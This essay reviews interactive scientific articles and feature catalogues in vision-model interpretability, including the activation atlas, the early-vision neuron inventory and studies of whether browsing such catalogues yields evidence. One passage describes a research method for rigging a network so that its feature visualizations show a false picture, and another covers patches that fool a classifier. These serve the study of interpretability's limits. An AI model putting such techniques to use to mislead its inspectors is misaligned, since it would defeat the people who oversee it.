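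The group with no tutorial finished only four points behind, which was not statistically significant either. Either the tutorials taught little or the test was too short to detect what people learned. How much people clicked and scrolled also had little or no relation to how much they improved. This trial is good evidence against a large benefit from adding interaction to a short article for the general public, but it can't settle whether there is a small one.

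Two studies found drawbacks to interactive visualizations. In *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026), people answered ten questions about a treatment timeline. They got 82% right with the original static figure, 87% with a redesigned static figure and 81% with an interactive prototype. The interactive version also took longer, 32 seconds per question against 26 for the redesign, and left people less confident in their answers. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026), readers of an interactive visualization were about as accurate as readers of plain text but took substantially longer. Readers of a version that unfolded as they scrolled were also about as accurate, and they did not take substantially longer.

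*Explorable Proofs* (2026) is the most favourable of the recent studies. Its interface let people open worked examples for individual steps of a written mathematical proof, backed by a formal version of the proof. An instructor more often preferred these readers' descriptions of the proof to those from a comparison group that had a chatbot. The readers with the interface also answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail. They opened 10.8 examples on average, while the chatbot users sent 2.8 queries. The paper acknowledges that the novelty of the interface may have helped, but examples were also easier to request, since they took a click rather than a typed sentence.

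The tasks partly explain these results. Someone looking up a date on a timeline only needs to see it, so having to operate a control first slows them down, while someone stuck on a step of a proof needs to try an example, which a good interface makes easy. Using a catalogue involves both kinds of task. Finding the entry for a known unit is a lookup, but working out what the unit responds to is more like testing a step of a proof. None of these trials used an inventory with thousands of entries, where a static version would also be slow to search.

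### What readers do when nobody is watching

Conlen added logging code to three articles, promoted them online and recorded how ordinary visitors behaved. People in a trial are paid to concentrate, but these visitors could leave whenever they liked. One article taught musical rhythm, one explained dimensionality reduction (ways of plotting data that has many variables), and one showed how to tune a guitar. The logs cover more than 70,000 visits.

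Most visits were short. The median desktop reader spent 86 seconds on the rhythm article, 116 on dimensionality reduction and 78 on the guitar. Phone users spent between a quarter and half as long. Many people scrolled quickly to the bottom before deciding whether to read. But many also used the figures. Desktop visitors to the guitar article plucked a median of 22 strings, and nearly a quarter tuned all six.

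These results seem to conflict with a claim, widespread among designers, that 85% of visitors to the New York Times ignored interactive graphics. Gregor Aisch, who had worked on the paper's graphics, traced the claim in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* to a number he had mentioned in a talk. He had measured how many readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015. About 15% had clicked, and the rest had ignored the button but not the graphic. Another talk and a blog post repeated the number before it reached the press. The Times did make fewer interactive pieces, though. Its deputy graphics editor, Archie Tse, said in a talk quoted by The Mario Blog that this was because "readers just want to scroll."

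By Distill's own count, over 6,000 people had opened the notebooks linked from its articles by August 2018. They were around 3% of the people who had viewed those articles, which implies an audience of roughly 200,000.

| What readers did | Which readers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Played a rhythm, often just by hovering | Desktop visitors to the rhythm article | 85% |
| Opened the details of another algorithm | Desktop visitors who reached the end of the dimensionality reduction article | 59% |
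| Tuned all six strings | Desktop visitors to the guitar article | 23% |
| Clicked a prominent button | Readers of some New York Times graphics | about 15% |
| Opened a notebook | Readers of Distill articles that linked to one | about 3% |
| Changed the settings of an advanced audio example | Desktop visitors to the guitar article | 2% |

The audiences and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the share of readers who take an action mostly falls as the action requires more effort. Readers can hover over a figure by accident, but to open a notebook they have to leave the article for a page of code. A low share can still be a large number of people. If one in a hundred of those 6,000 readers ran a serious experiment, that would be 60 experiments that might not otherwise have happened. However, Distill counted only notebook openings, so its figure doesn't show what people did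 next. Conlen's logs record which elements visitors used, but there was no static version to compare against, so they don't show whether the interaction helped.

A few active readers can help everyone else. Aisch describes a graphic of election results in 20 European countries, with party names and vote shares in tooltips, the small boxes that appear when a reader hovers. Devoted readers checked these details and reported so many errors that the piece set a record for corrections. Aisch thought none of the errors would have been found without the tooltips. A catalogue of features has thousands of interpretations that could be wrong, so it stands to gain even more from a few such readers.

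Aisch advised against putting crucial information where readers have to click to see it. Conlen's logs support this. Of the desktop readers who reached the end of the dimensionality reduction article, 41% never opened the other algorithms, which they would have needed to know about to use the technique properly. Catalogues can have the same problem. In the 2017 appendix, a reader who doesn't click on the unit for turtle shells and fretted instruments may learn only half of what it responds to. A visible mark on units that seem to have several meanings would take little space, and people who only scroll would see it.

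### Access and decay

Some readers can't use interactive figures. Conlen notes that these figures need extra development to work with screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, and may be of little benefit even then. Scroll-driven movement gives some people motion sickness. In the Storybench interview, Conlen added that heavy pages can be impossible to load on a slow mobile network. *Transformer Explainer* has to download an entire language model, so it includes five prompts with precomputed results for people who would otherwise have to wait.

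Catalogues of pictures are especially hard to make accessible. A chart can come with a table of its numbers, but a feature visualization has no obvious equivalent in words except someone's interpretation. The 2017 appendix has so few captions that it offers very little to a reader who can't see the images. Automatic descriptions would help, including for the dataset examples, which are ordinary photographs and much easier to describe.

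Interactive articles are also hard to preserve because they depend on browsers and code libraries that keep changing. The survey warned that some could break within a few years. PDFs are much less likely to break. Hohman and Conlen, who edited the interactive magazine *The Parametric Press*, let readers download an archive file of each article and replay it without the original website. Conlen later built Fidyll, a tool that produces an interactive article, a low-motion version, a PDF, slides and a video from one source. Authors using Fidyll had to write 80 to 90% less code around their text than with Conlen's earlier system.

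AI is further reducing the work of making interactive articles. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* presents a system in which people and AI agents generate interactive documents together, and *Evaluating Interactivity* proposes ways to assess AI-generated explorable explanations automatically. With less work per article, it should be easier to offer a static or spoken alternative as well, but there will also be more code to maintain.

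The survey's interactive figures appear in Conlen's dissertation as still images, with captions describing what readers could have done online. A map of bird recordings, for example, no longer plays sound. A catalogue of network features would lose less in print, since a picture of fur is still recognizable on paper, but only if someone had also saved the photographs that appear when readers click.

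## Catalogue-style findings: the activation atlas and the inventory of early vision

A catalogue-style finding covers many items within a stated scope, so readers know what it should include. It describes each item in the same ways and lists the items in an order that helps readers find one and compare it with its neighbours. How much a catalogue loses on paper depends partly on these features.

A catalogue differs from a gallery of chosen examples in scope. The 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization* has a picture for every unit in nine layers of InceptionV1, so a reader who looks through all of layer 4c and finds nothing resembling a staircase has learned a little about that layer. A newcomer might learn more from the layer's forty most striking pictures, but could not conclude anything from the absence of a staircase, because whoever chose the pictures might have left it out.

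Galleries can still be very important. Olah and colleagues compared their field with early microscopy, which languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The book is a gallery because Hooke had no defined set of objects to cover. By contrast, the researchers who recently mapped the right optic lobe of a male fruit fly produced a catalogue by sorting its 53,000 neurons into 727 types.

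Readers look up individual entries in a catalogue, whereas the items in a hypothesis test, however many there are, serve as a sample. Readers of Zhao and colleagues' trial of interactive articles, for example, have no reason to look up any one of its 605 participants. A catalogue of units in a layer also differs from a benchmark table because it doesn't rank its entries. A benchmark table scores every row on the same scale, and readers mostly want to know which model came top.

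Olah and colleagues thought their field had no agreed way to judge such work. Researchers from machine learning tended to want benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed natural science as a third model, in which researchers treat a network somewhat like an organism and make claims about it that could turn out false. A catalogue fits this model as the descriptive stage, but that doesn't settle whether browsing one can prove anything.

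*DisParQ* (2026) accompanies a website of visual concepts from image models. The page for each concept shows its strongest, typical and weakest matches, the classes it appears in, and the concepts it most often appears with. Showing only the strongest matches would make most concepts look purer than they are.

Two Distill articles fit this definition. One is a map of a layer's activity, and the other is a list of neurons sorted by hand.

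### Building an activation atlas

The 2017 appendix shows neurons one at a time, but a network rarely uses them that way. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than its words do. They therefore catalogued the combinations of neurons that occur when InceptionV1 looks at photographs. For one layer, the procedure is:

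1. Run a million images from ImageNet's training set through the network. From each, pick one position at random, away from the edges, and record how active every channel is there. For a layer with 512 channels, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Use an algorithm called UMAP to place each list as a point on a flat plane, with similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists that fall in each cell.
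4. Generate a feature visualization for each average, and put it in the cell as an icon.
5. Label the cell with the class, such as "lemon" or "sandbar", that its activations support most.

Cells can also vary in size, so that the common combinations take up more room.

The fourth step needed a change to the usual method. Let v be the average for a cell and h the activations that the generated image currently produces. The standard approach adjusts the image to increase the dot product h·v, which grows when h points in the same direction as v but also when h simply gets longer. An h twice as long as it needs to be and 60 degrees off course scores as well as one that points the right way, because cos 60° is one half. Carter and colleagues therefore maximized

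(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. With n = 4, the badly aimed h scores only a sixteenth as much as the well-aimed one. They also found that rescaling the activations to remove their correlations, known as whitening, improved the pictures, and admitted that they didn't fully understand why.

The labels come from a simpler calculation. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. To estimate how much the activations h contribute to class c, the method computes

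h · ∇ₕ logit_c,

which multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it, then adds up the results. A cell's label is the class with the highest average contribution. In 5b, the last layer before the scores, the relationship is linear and the estimate is straightforward. In early layers the contributions are tiny and the labels fairly arbitrary, since a patch of texture could belong to almost anything.

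### Reading the map

The atlas of layer 4c has animal heads in the top left corner, with fur below them, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground. Further down, the animals disappear and the ground turns to sand and then water. People, text and fruit have their own regions. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the cells showing people are labelled with things they hold or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The skin colour in those icons is uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspected this reflected the training photographs.

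Some routes across the map follow a meaningful change, such as from a single person to a crowd or from plants in focus to blurred ones. Carter and colleagues warned that they drew these routes afterwards on the flattened map and didn't know how the routes ran in the original 512-dimensional space.

In the activation atlas, some concepts separate in later layers and others merge. Layer 4a has one vague area for mammals, but by layer 4b people and animals have separate areas, with some food between them. Sand and water have separate cells in layer 4c, and both cells support the class "sandbar". By layer 5b, a single cell combines sand and water.

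A reader can also filter an atlas by class. Filtering layer 4d for "fireboat" highlights three regions, which show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network distinguishes the two classes largely by the water. In a Google announcement with the same title as the Distill article, Carter (2019) gives the simpler example of an atlas made only from activations that support "red fox". It contains pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow.

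### Ten patches on a thousand images

The most useful discoveries came from comparing two classes. Carter and colleagues plotted activations with those favouring "snorkel" on the left and those favouring "scuba diver" on the right. Among the sharks on the right, they found a round, shiny, metallic shape whose label showed that it mainly supported "steam locomotive". They inferred that the network was using parts of its locomotive detector to recognize air tanks. A similar plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark" showed what looked like a baseball on the shark side, apparently because red stitching on white leather resembles teeth and a pink mouth.

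They then tested these guesses. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball changed it to "baseball". For a wider test, they pasted each of ten such patches onto 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The answer changed to the intended class in about two images out of five, or about half when they could choose the most effective size and the best of the four corners. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that a patch wasn't working just by covering part of the picture.

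The patches' success rates varied widely. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the atlas with Google's, reported that noodles in the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some other patches reached 93%. The average was no better than about one in two, so others must have done much worse than the best ones. OpenAI still found the noodles particularly interesting. A baseball works because one detector responds to two different things, while noodles work because the network has learned that they appear with woks, which is true of the photographs but isn't what makes a pan a wok.

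Carter and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this result. They tested one network, and many comparisons between classes yielded no idea for a patch. Patches that a program optimizes to fool a network work far more reliably. But the atlas gave them the idea of trying a baseball, which nobody would otherwise have had a reason to try.

### Limits of the atlas

An atlas can only show combinations that occur in its sample. Carter and colleagues used a million activations but found that 100,000 were often enough, so for common concepts the number of activations matters less than the choice of photographs. Their atlas catalogues InceptionV1's response to ImageNet, and other photographs would produce a different atlas. They suggested that someone with an unfamiliar collection of images could run it through a known network and read the resulting atlas as a histogram of what the collection contains.

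The map also depends on the layout algorithm and the cell size. UMAP and t-SNE, an older algorithm for the same job, are both reasonable choices but can give different layouts. Cells that are too large can hide something important by averaging, as wide bars can in a histogram. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) raised the more basic objection that flattening distorts neighbourhoods. A cell may therefore average activations that were far apart in the original space, and its icon may then depict something the network never represents.

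Their alternative groups activations before any flattening. It sorts them by length into overlapping bands, finds clusters within each band, and links clusters that share members. The branches of the resulting graph can show where the network begins to distinguish two classes, such as deer and horses. Carter and colleagues had also tried several clustering methods, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. A grid also keeps everything in place while the reader zooms. Their choice of the more readable version is defensible for an overview, but makes it less suitable for taking measurements.

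The atlases of different layers are not aligned, so fruit may be at the top of one and the bottom of the next. *Summit* (2019), an interactive system for exploring InceptionV1, avoids this in one of its views by mapping whole classes instead of activations. The same classes exist at every layer, so the view can animate their movement when the reader clicks on another layer. An atlas can't animate its grid cells this way because they have no counterparts in the next layer.

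Carter and colleagues also thought atlases were nearly useless for comparing two slightly different models. They can be informative when the models are very different. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both were 99.0% accurate. The wide network's atlas had separate regions for 4s with closed tops, 2s with loops and 7s with a crossbar, while the narrow network's did not.

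Gilboa and Gur-Ari guessed that this extra detail, noticed on a map, would help a wide network learn a new task. They trained networks of various widths to tell how far a digit had shifted sideways, then retrained only the last layer to name the digit. Wider networks did much better at the second task, though width made almost no difference to the first. Some of the gain may have come about because the narrowest networks had fewer neurons than the image had pixels. But the effect also appeared with photographs, when networks trained on broad categories had to learn finer ones.

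The last limit is the hardest to fix. A layer's neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways. An atlas shows combinations that occur, but not which neurons make them up or which other combinations would make sense. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) recovers a little of this information with an atlas for a single feature, which arranges images by how they excite or inhibit it.

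### What the web page added to the atlas

The atlas meets the definition of a catalogue because it has many items, a scope, a standard description and a very informative order. The fit is awkward, though, since its items are products of the grid. The next run may divide the plane differently, so a researcher has no lasting way to refer to the cell with the baseball stitching. By comparison, OpenAI Microscope, a website of neuron pictures, has a page for each neuron.

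The interactive form mattered most where a printed article would have had to choose fixed cell sizes or a few examples. In parts of the activation atlas article, the grid gets finer as the reader zooms in. A PDF could print a coarse atlas and a fine one, but readers would lose their place going from a vague patch of green in one to particular leaves in the other. The article also has an explorer for browsing the activation patterns of many classes across several layers. Carter and colleagues admitted that they had cherry-picked the close-ups for "fireboat" and "streetcar", and pointed readers to the explorer for the rest.

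The explorer couldn't cover all 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The article compares three pairs closely and provides a notebook in which readers can compare the others and look for patches. The notebook is code and would have worked just as well with a PDF.

A PDF could also have come with the numbers, in a data file giving the position, average activations and class contributions of every cell. That file would be more useful than the web page to somebody who wanted to reanalyse the atlas. The tour of layer 4c needs only a dozen still pictures, and the patch test fits in a small table. Readers of the PDF would mainly have lost the ability to explore the atlas freely, which is how Carter and colleagues found the baseball.

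### 1,056 neurons in families

In 2020 Olah's team at OpenAI published the second catalogue, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. It covers all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers, about a tenth of the total, and sorts them into families. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves at different angles. The project grew out of Olah's wish to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1.

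| Layer | Neurons | Typical families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges and colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges in any exact position, with either side dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, very small heads |

Sorting neurons into families gets harder in deeper layers. The newsletter *Dynamically Typed* noted in its review at the time that two families cover 85% of the first layer, while the fifth layer needs more than a dozen. Many neurons in layer 3b seem partway to detecting some part of an animal but still respond to a lot of other things. The team found these frustrating to describe.

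The team classified each neuron by looking at its feature visualization, dataset examples, and its connections to the layers before and after it. The connections often made the description more precise. For example, one neuron in layer 3a responds to black-and-white images. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it is active when none of them are and roughly detects the absence of colour.

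Sorting by hand also revealed details that an automatic method had missed. Net Dissect, which labels a neuron with the concept its activity matches best, had associated unit 372 of layer 3b with cats, but the team thought the unit detected whiskers pointing left. Net Dissect's labels came only from a list of concepts its makers had supplied, which presumably didn't include left-pointing whiskers.

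Researchers studied some neurons far more closely than others. They wrote two articles about curve detectors but spent only a few minutes on many other neurons. Even five minutes on each neuron would take 88 hours, so this unevenness was probably unavoidable. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors detect curves, including a version of the circuit they rebuilt with hand-set weights. *Curve Detectors* points out that artificial curves are easy to generate, which made this family a good one to start with. But entries in a catalogue look much the same regardless of how long somebody studied each neuron.

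### Whether the families are real

The team called its families ad hoc. It suspected that some were real, but it had grouped others only for convenience or with little confidence. It defended the sorting by comparing it with the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev is said to have found the table's pattern by rearranging cards for the elements, long before anyone could explain it, though some historians doubt the story about the cards. Biology is a safer example, since naturalists were classifying species well before Darwin or genetics.

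Some of these families appear in more than one network, which makes the classification more useful. Going through layer 3a neuron by neuron, the team found fifteen that responded to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other, which nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) tested them with artificial images, varying the angle of the boundary and the difference between the two sides. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together they covered every angle. Similar detectors appeared in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, about 30% of the way through each.

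Those networks are all of the same general type as InceptionV1, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a family of curve detectors in a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Each detector responds to one angle, and together they cover all angles. Because curves are among the simplest things in the inventory, this is weak evidence on whether units for parted fur would also recur.

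In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. The neurons that detect curves leave gaps at certain angles, and Gorton found learned features that filled several of them. A neuron in conv2d1 that was left unclassified in the inventory split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. Another neuron, which responded to curves at two very different angles, split mostly into two ordinary curve detectors. Gorton described this as an early report based on examples and didn't claim to show how common such cases are.

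These results show a weakness in relying on a stated scope. The inventory is complete for neurons, but it misses features if the network represents some curves only by combinations of neurons. A reader who downloads a list of the network's curve detectors needs to know whether it lists neurons or features.

Gorton also tried to find the families automatically, in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). The method shows the network each image in 32 versions, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. It learns features that account for the responses to all 32 at once. Two features then count as similar if some rotation or flip makes one match the other:

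S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the vectors that describe the two features and g runs through the 32 transformations. On a map of layer 3b built from these similarities, the features form clusters that largely match the hand-made families. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave much blurrier groups.

This is encouraging, but part of the agreement is built in, because the measure treats a curve and its rotated copy as the same and many of the hand-made families consist of rotated copies. The separation of curves, lines and boundaries, which matches the inventory, is more informative. Some of the borders look less natural. The cluster of divots and corners ranges continuously from rounded to sharp, so anyone who wants two families has to decide where to divide it.

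Curve detectors may form a continuum too. Gorton cites evidence that they lie on a manifold, a smooth surface in the space of activations, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) looks for whole manifolds of visual concepts instead of single features. If so, the number of curve detectors is somewhat like the eight or sixteen directions marked on a compass, chosen for convenience rather than discovered in the network.

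### Long entries in the Circuits thread

The inventory was the second article in Distill's Circuits thread. The editors thought the natural way to publish this research was in short papers, each on one circuit or one small family of features, which is an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper. They invited a series of such papers, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and kept adding to it as the work went on. Discussion took place in an open Slack channel. The authors already in the thread decided what else to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

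Articles in the thread could be at an earlier stage than a full Distill paper. The editors described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays. They weren't sure it would work and planned to try two threads before deciding whether to continue.

The thread format suited a catalogue because later articles could expand on its entries. The thread eventually had nine articles. Several of them each cover a single family from the inventory in more detail, and others describe general patterns, such as the tendency of similar neurons to gather in the same branch of a layer. For example, the inventory lists high-low frequency detectors briefly, and an article published nine months later presents the tests. In an ordinary journal, the team would have had to delay the list until the detailed work was done or publish it with no obvious place for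 the follow-up.

### What a PDF of the inventory would lose

The inventory uses feature visualizations as names. Hundreds of unit numbers are hard to remember, so a small picture stands for each neuron, much as a descriptive variable name stands for a value in a program. The picture is not meant as a full account of what the neuron does. Both the picture names and the grouping of neurons into families would work well in print.

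The connections between neurons would not fit in a printed article. A reader can click on any neuron to see its weights to the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in the previous layer, and to another 50 in the next. These weights form up to about 100,000 small grids of numbers, which would fill some 2,000 pages at 50 grids to a page. The article discusses only a handful of circuits in detail. The team offered the rest to readers worried about cherry-picking, as Carter and colleagues had done with their class explorer.

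A data file could hold all of this, and a researcher with the right software can extract the weights from the trained network in minutes. Without the interactive version, the people who would lose out are mainly readers who are curious but not committed. One reader, writing in *Dynamically Typed*, spent "a solid hour" zooming in on the taxonomy, and few people would do that if they first had to load a network and write some code.

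The inventory provides its taxonomy, the part other researchers were most likely to reuse, as five downloadable JSON files, one per layer. JSON is a plain-text format that any programming language can read, so a program can look up which family unit 372 belongs to without parsing the article.

A Princeton University website hosts a 36-page PDF of *Zoom In*, the inventory's companion article. The PDF keeps the text and the pictures of curves and dog heads, but where the original lets readers open the weights of particular neurons, the PDF only links to pages on a Google storage server. If that server closes, readers of the PDF will lose access to the weights, which they could have used to check the rest of the article.

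## Can browsing count as evidence?

Losing access to the weights matters only if readers who look at them can learn whether the article is right. The makers of Distill's catalogues assumed that they can. On this view a browsable display is evidence for a finding, like a slide under a microscope, as well as an illustration of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A summary statistic can hide most of what is in a large body of data, and a young field doesn't yet know which statistics to trust.
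2. Researchers therefore have to look at the data itself, and there is too much of it to look at without custom, often interactive, displays.
3. Some patterns in these displays are too complex to be noise or an artifact of the method, so they must come from the network.
4. A display of every item lets readers check that the author didn't show only the good cases.
5. Browsing a catalogue can therefore provide evidence about a network.

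Olah and Jermyn set out premises 1 to 3 in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). Olah's team gave the fourth as their reason for making the weights in the inventory of early vision clickable.

### Numbers that hide the problem

Olah and Jermyn begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation. On a graph, one is a loose scatter around a line and another is a smooth curve. The third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical stack with one point far to the side.

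A statistician who suspected a curve could have calculated a number that detects it, so the quartet isn't an argument against statistics in general. The problem is not knowing what to suspect. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers have this problem, like a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy without having heard of nuclear physics. They are scathing about papers that carefully measure a metric without establishing that it tracks the property of interest.

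Their own team had nearly made this mistake. The usual training penalty for a sparse autoencoder, which is proportional to each feature's activity, x, makes active features weaker than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to fix this with the penalty

(A/B) tanh(Bx),

whose slope is A when x is zero and falls towards nothing as x grows. A barely active feature gets the usual push towards zero, while a strongly active one is left alone. Autoencoders trained this way did better on both of the team's main measures, often by a wide margin. They used fewer features at a time and preserved more of the language model's performance. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, the worst of them more than 10% of the time. The team couldn't correct this and put the method aside.

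This is a good example of researchers trusting browsing over the numbers, though an easy one, because they wanted features that people could understand and reading the features was the most direct way to check. They needed another statistic, how often each feature is active, to explain what had gone wrong, and they knew to calculate it because they had looked at the features.

Premise 2 is mostly a matter of scale. A line plot works in any field, but only after someone reduces each item to one or two numbers. The inventory's roughly 100,000 grids of weights can't be reduced that way without losing their layout. Olah and Jermyn compare researchers who build their own displays to early chemists who made their own glassware.

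### The signal of structure

People see patterns everywhere, so researchers who rely on looking need some way to tell which patterns are real. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", which is structure in the observations that can't be an artifact of measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet. They describe it as an informal version of statistical significance. Unlike a significance test, it doesn't need a hypothesis in advance, because the pattern is far too elaborate to be noise.

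One example is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. A curve detector in layer 3b receives input from each curve detector in layer 3a through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two detectors respond to curves at similar angles, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. If the angles are opposite, the weights along that curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the angle that the detector responds to.

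If a pattern has probability p of appearing by luck in one display, someone who searches N displays should expect about Np false finds. Suppose each of the 25 weights in a grid were positive or negative at random. A particular layout would then appear about once in 2²⁵ (34 million) grids, so a search of 100,000 grids should turn up about 0.003 of them. But a viewer who would have been equally impressed by a thousand other shapes should expect about three. Luck could therefore explain one striking grid, even if neighbouring weights were independent, which they aren't, but it could not explain a family of grids with the same layout, each rotated to match its detector.

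The weights are numbers stored in the network, so their pattern can't come from a photograph or from a program that generates images, two rival explanations besides noise. That leaves training as the likely source. Calling the units *curve* detectors does depend on pictures and photographs, and Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue over that interpretation, but they think it is beyond argument that the weights are organized.

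Saliency maps are an example of a display that can't count as evidence on its own. A saliency map shades an input image to show which pixels most affected the network's answer. Some methods produce crisp, detailed maps, but much of the detail is just the outline of whatever was in the photograph. Since the photograph and the network both contribute to the map, its structure can't show what the network is doing without further argument or experiment. One such experiment is to give the network random weights and see whether the map still shows the outline. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) points out that many saliency methods have failed simple checks.

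Most of what a feature catalogue displays has the same difficulty, because only the weights come from the network alone. A feature visualization also depends on the program that optimizes the image, top examples also depend on the dataset, and a written label depends on whoever or whatever wrote it.

### What open browsing protects against

Olah and Jermyn argue that a striking enough pattern still counts as evidence even if it was cherry-picked. Hooke's cells, for example, would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first and left them out of his book. This argument holds if the claim is only that the pattern exists, but anyone who says that *most* units are interpretable also needs to show the units they left out.

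A complete catalogue helps here because it includes the muddled units. Readers of the 2017 appendix can see for themselves how many there are. They would do best to open entries at random, because someone who browses freely through 500 entries will mostly remember the good ones, which is also a form of cherry-picking.

If the display is bad, even a complete catalogue will mislead readers on every page. Completeness also does little for people who never leave the main path, like many of the readers in Conlen's logs. Labels can bias even a diligent reader. For example, someone who opens unit 372 expecting cats may not notice that the whiskers all point left.

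*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests both the display and the worry about cherry-picking. Participants saw two photographs and chose the one they thought strongly activated a particular channel of InceptionV1. As a guide, they also saw images that activated the channel very strongly and others that activated it very little. These guide images were either feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method, or real photographs.

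| Images shown as guidance | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% correct | 92% correct |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the visualizations did help. But ordinary photographs, the simple baseline, helped more, and people were faster and more confident with them. Experts in this kind of network did no better than non-experts.

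Cherry-picking mattered less than the display. People did only slightly better on channels that Olah's team had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, the experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference.

These scores are probably close to the best people could do, because the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Photographs may also have had an advantage as guides because the questions were about photographs, though most people want to know how an image classifier responds to them. The last row matters most for a catalogue, because the first view in the 2017 appendix shows only one optimized picture per unit, and readers have to click to see the better evidence. People given only one such picture were right about two times in three.

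### Pictures that mislead on every page

Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be badly misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that starts from two existing units, one that responds to feathers and one to doughnuts. The circuit also contains a classifier trained to tell photographs from optimized images, with 99.5% accuracy. If the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the feather signal and blocks the doughnut signal. For an optimized image, or the noise that optimization starts from, it does the reverse. The resulting unit detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

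They gave every unit in the last layer the wrong picture this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a different network produce nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy. A reader could therefore browse all 512 entries without learning anything true about the units.

Nobody suspects that InceptionV1's makers did this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the unmodified network. They fed visualizations of last-layer units, which each stand for one class, back through the network. In each layer, they compared the resulting activations with those from photographs. A score of 1 meant that a visualization of, say, a cat was as similar to cat photographs as these were to one another, and 0 meant that it was no more similar to them than photographs of something else were. The score was around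 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs. That conclusion seems too broad, because they tested only class units in a single layer. A cat image made by optimization could have odd textures and still correctly show what excites the cat unit. But the middle layers supposedly detect parts of objects, which the optimized image ought to share with a photograph of a cat, so the lack of similarity in those layers is hard to dismiss.

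They also proved a theorem about what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation f(x) lies between f_min and f_max. Someone who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2.

A perfect feature visualization gives an input where f is highest, and perhaps another where it is lowest. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting these inputs guarantees a smaller error than the midpoint guess, because for any f there is another function with the same extremes that behaves very differently on other inputs.

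This is a worst case, and visualizations of real units are evidently more informative, since Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance. Their results and the theorem fit Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always to combine them with other evidence such as real examples.

### Real examples can mislead too

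Real examples can also mislead, because the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron may show a different pattern in each dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A reader shown only one of these lists would have found it a convincing catalogue entry.

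For a wider test, the researchers used four collections totalling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets, so the patterns weren't noise. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

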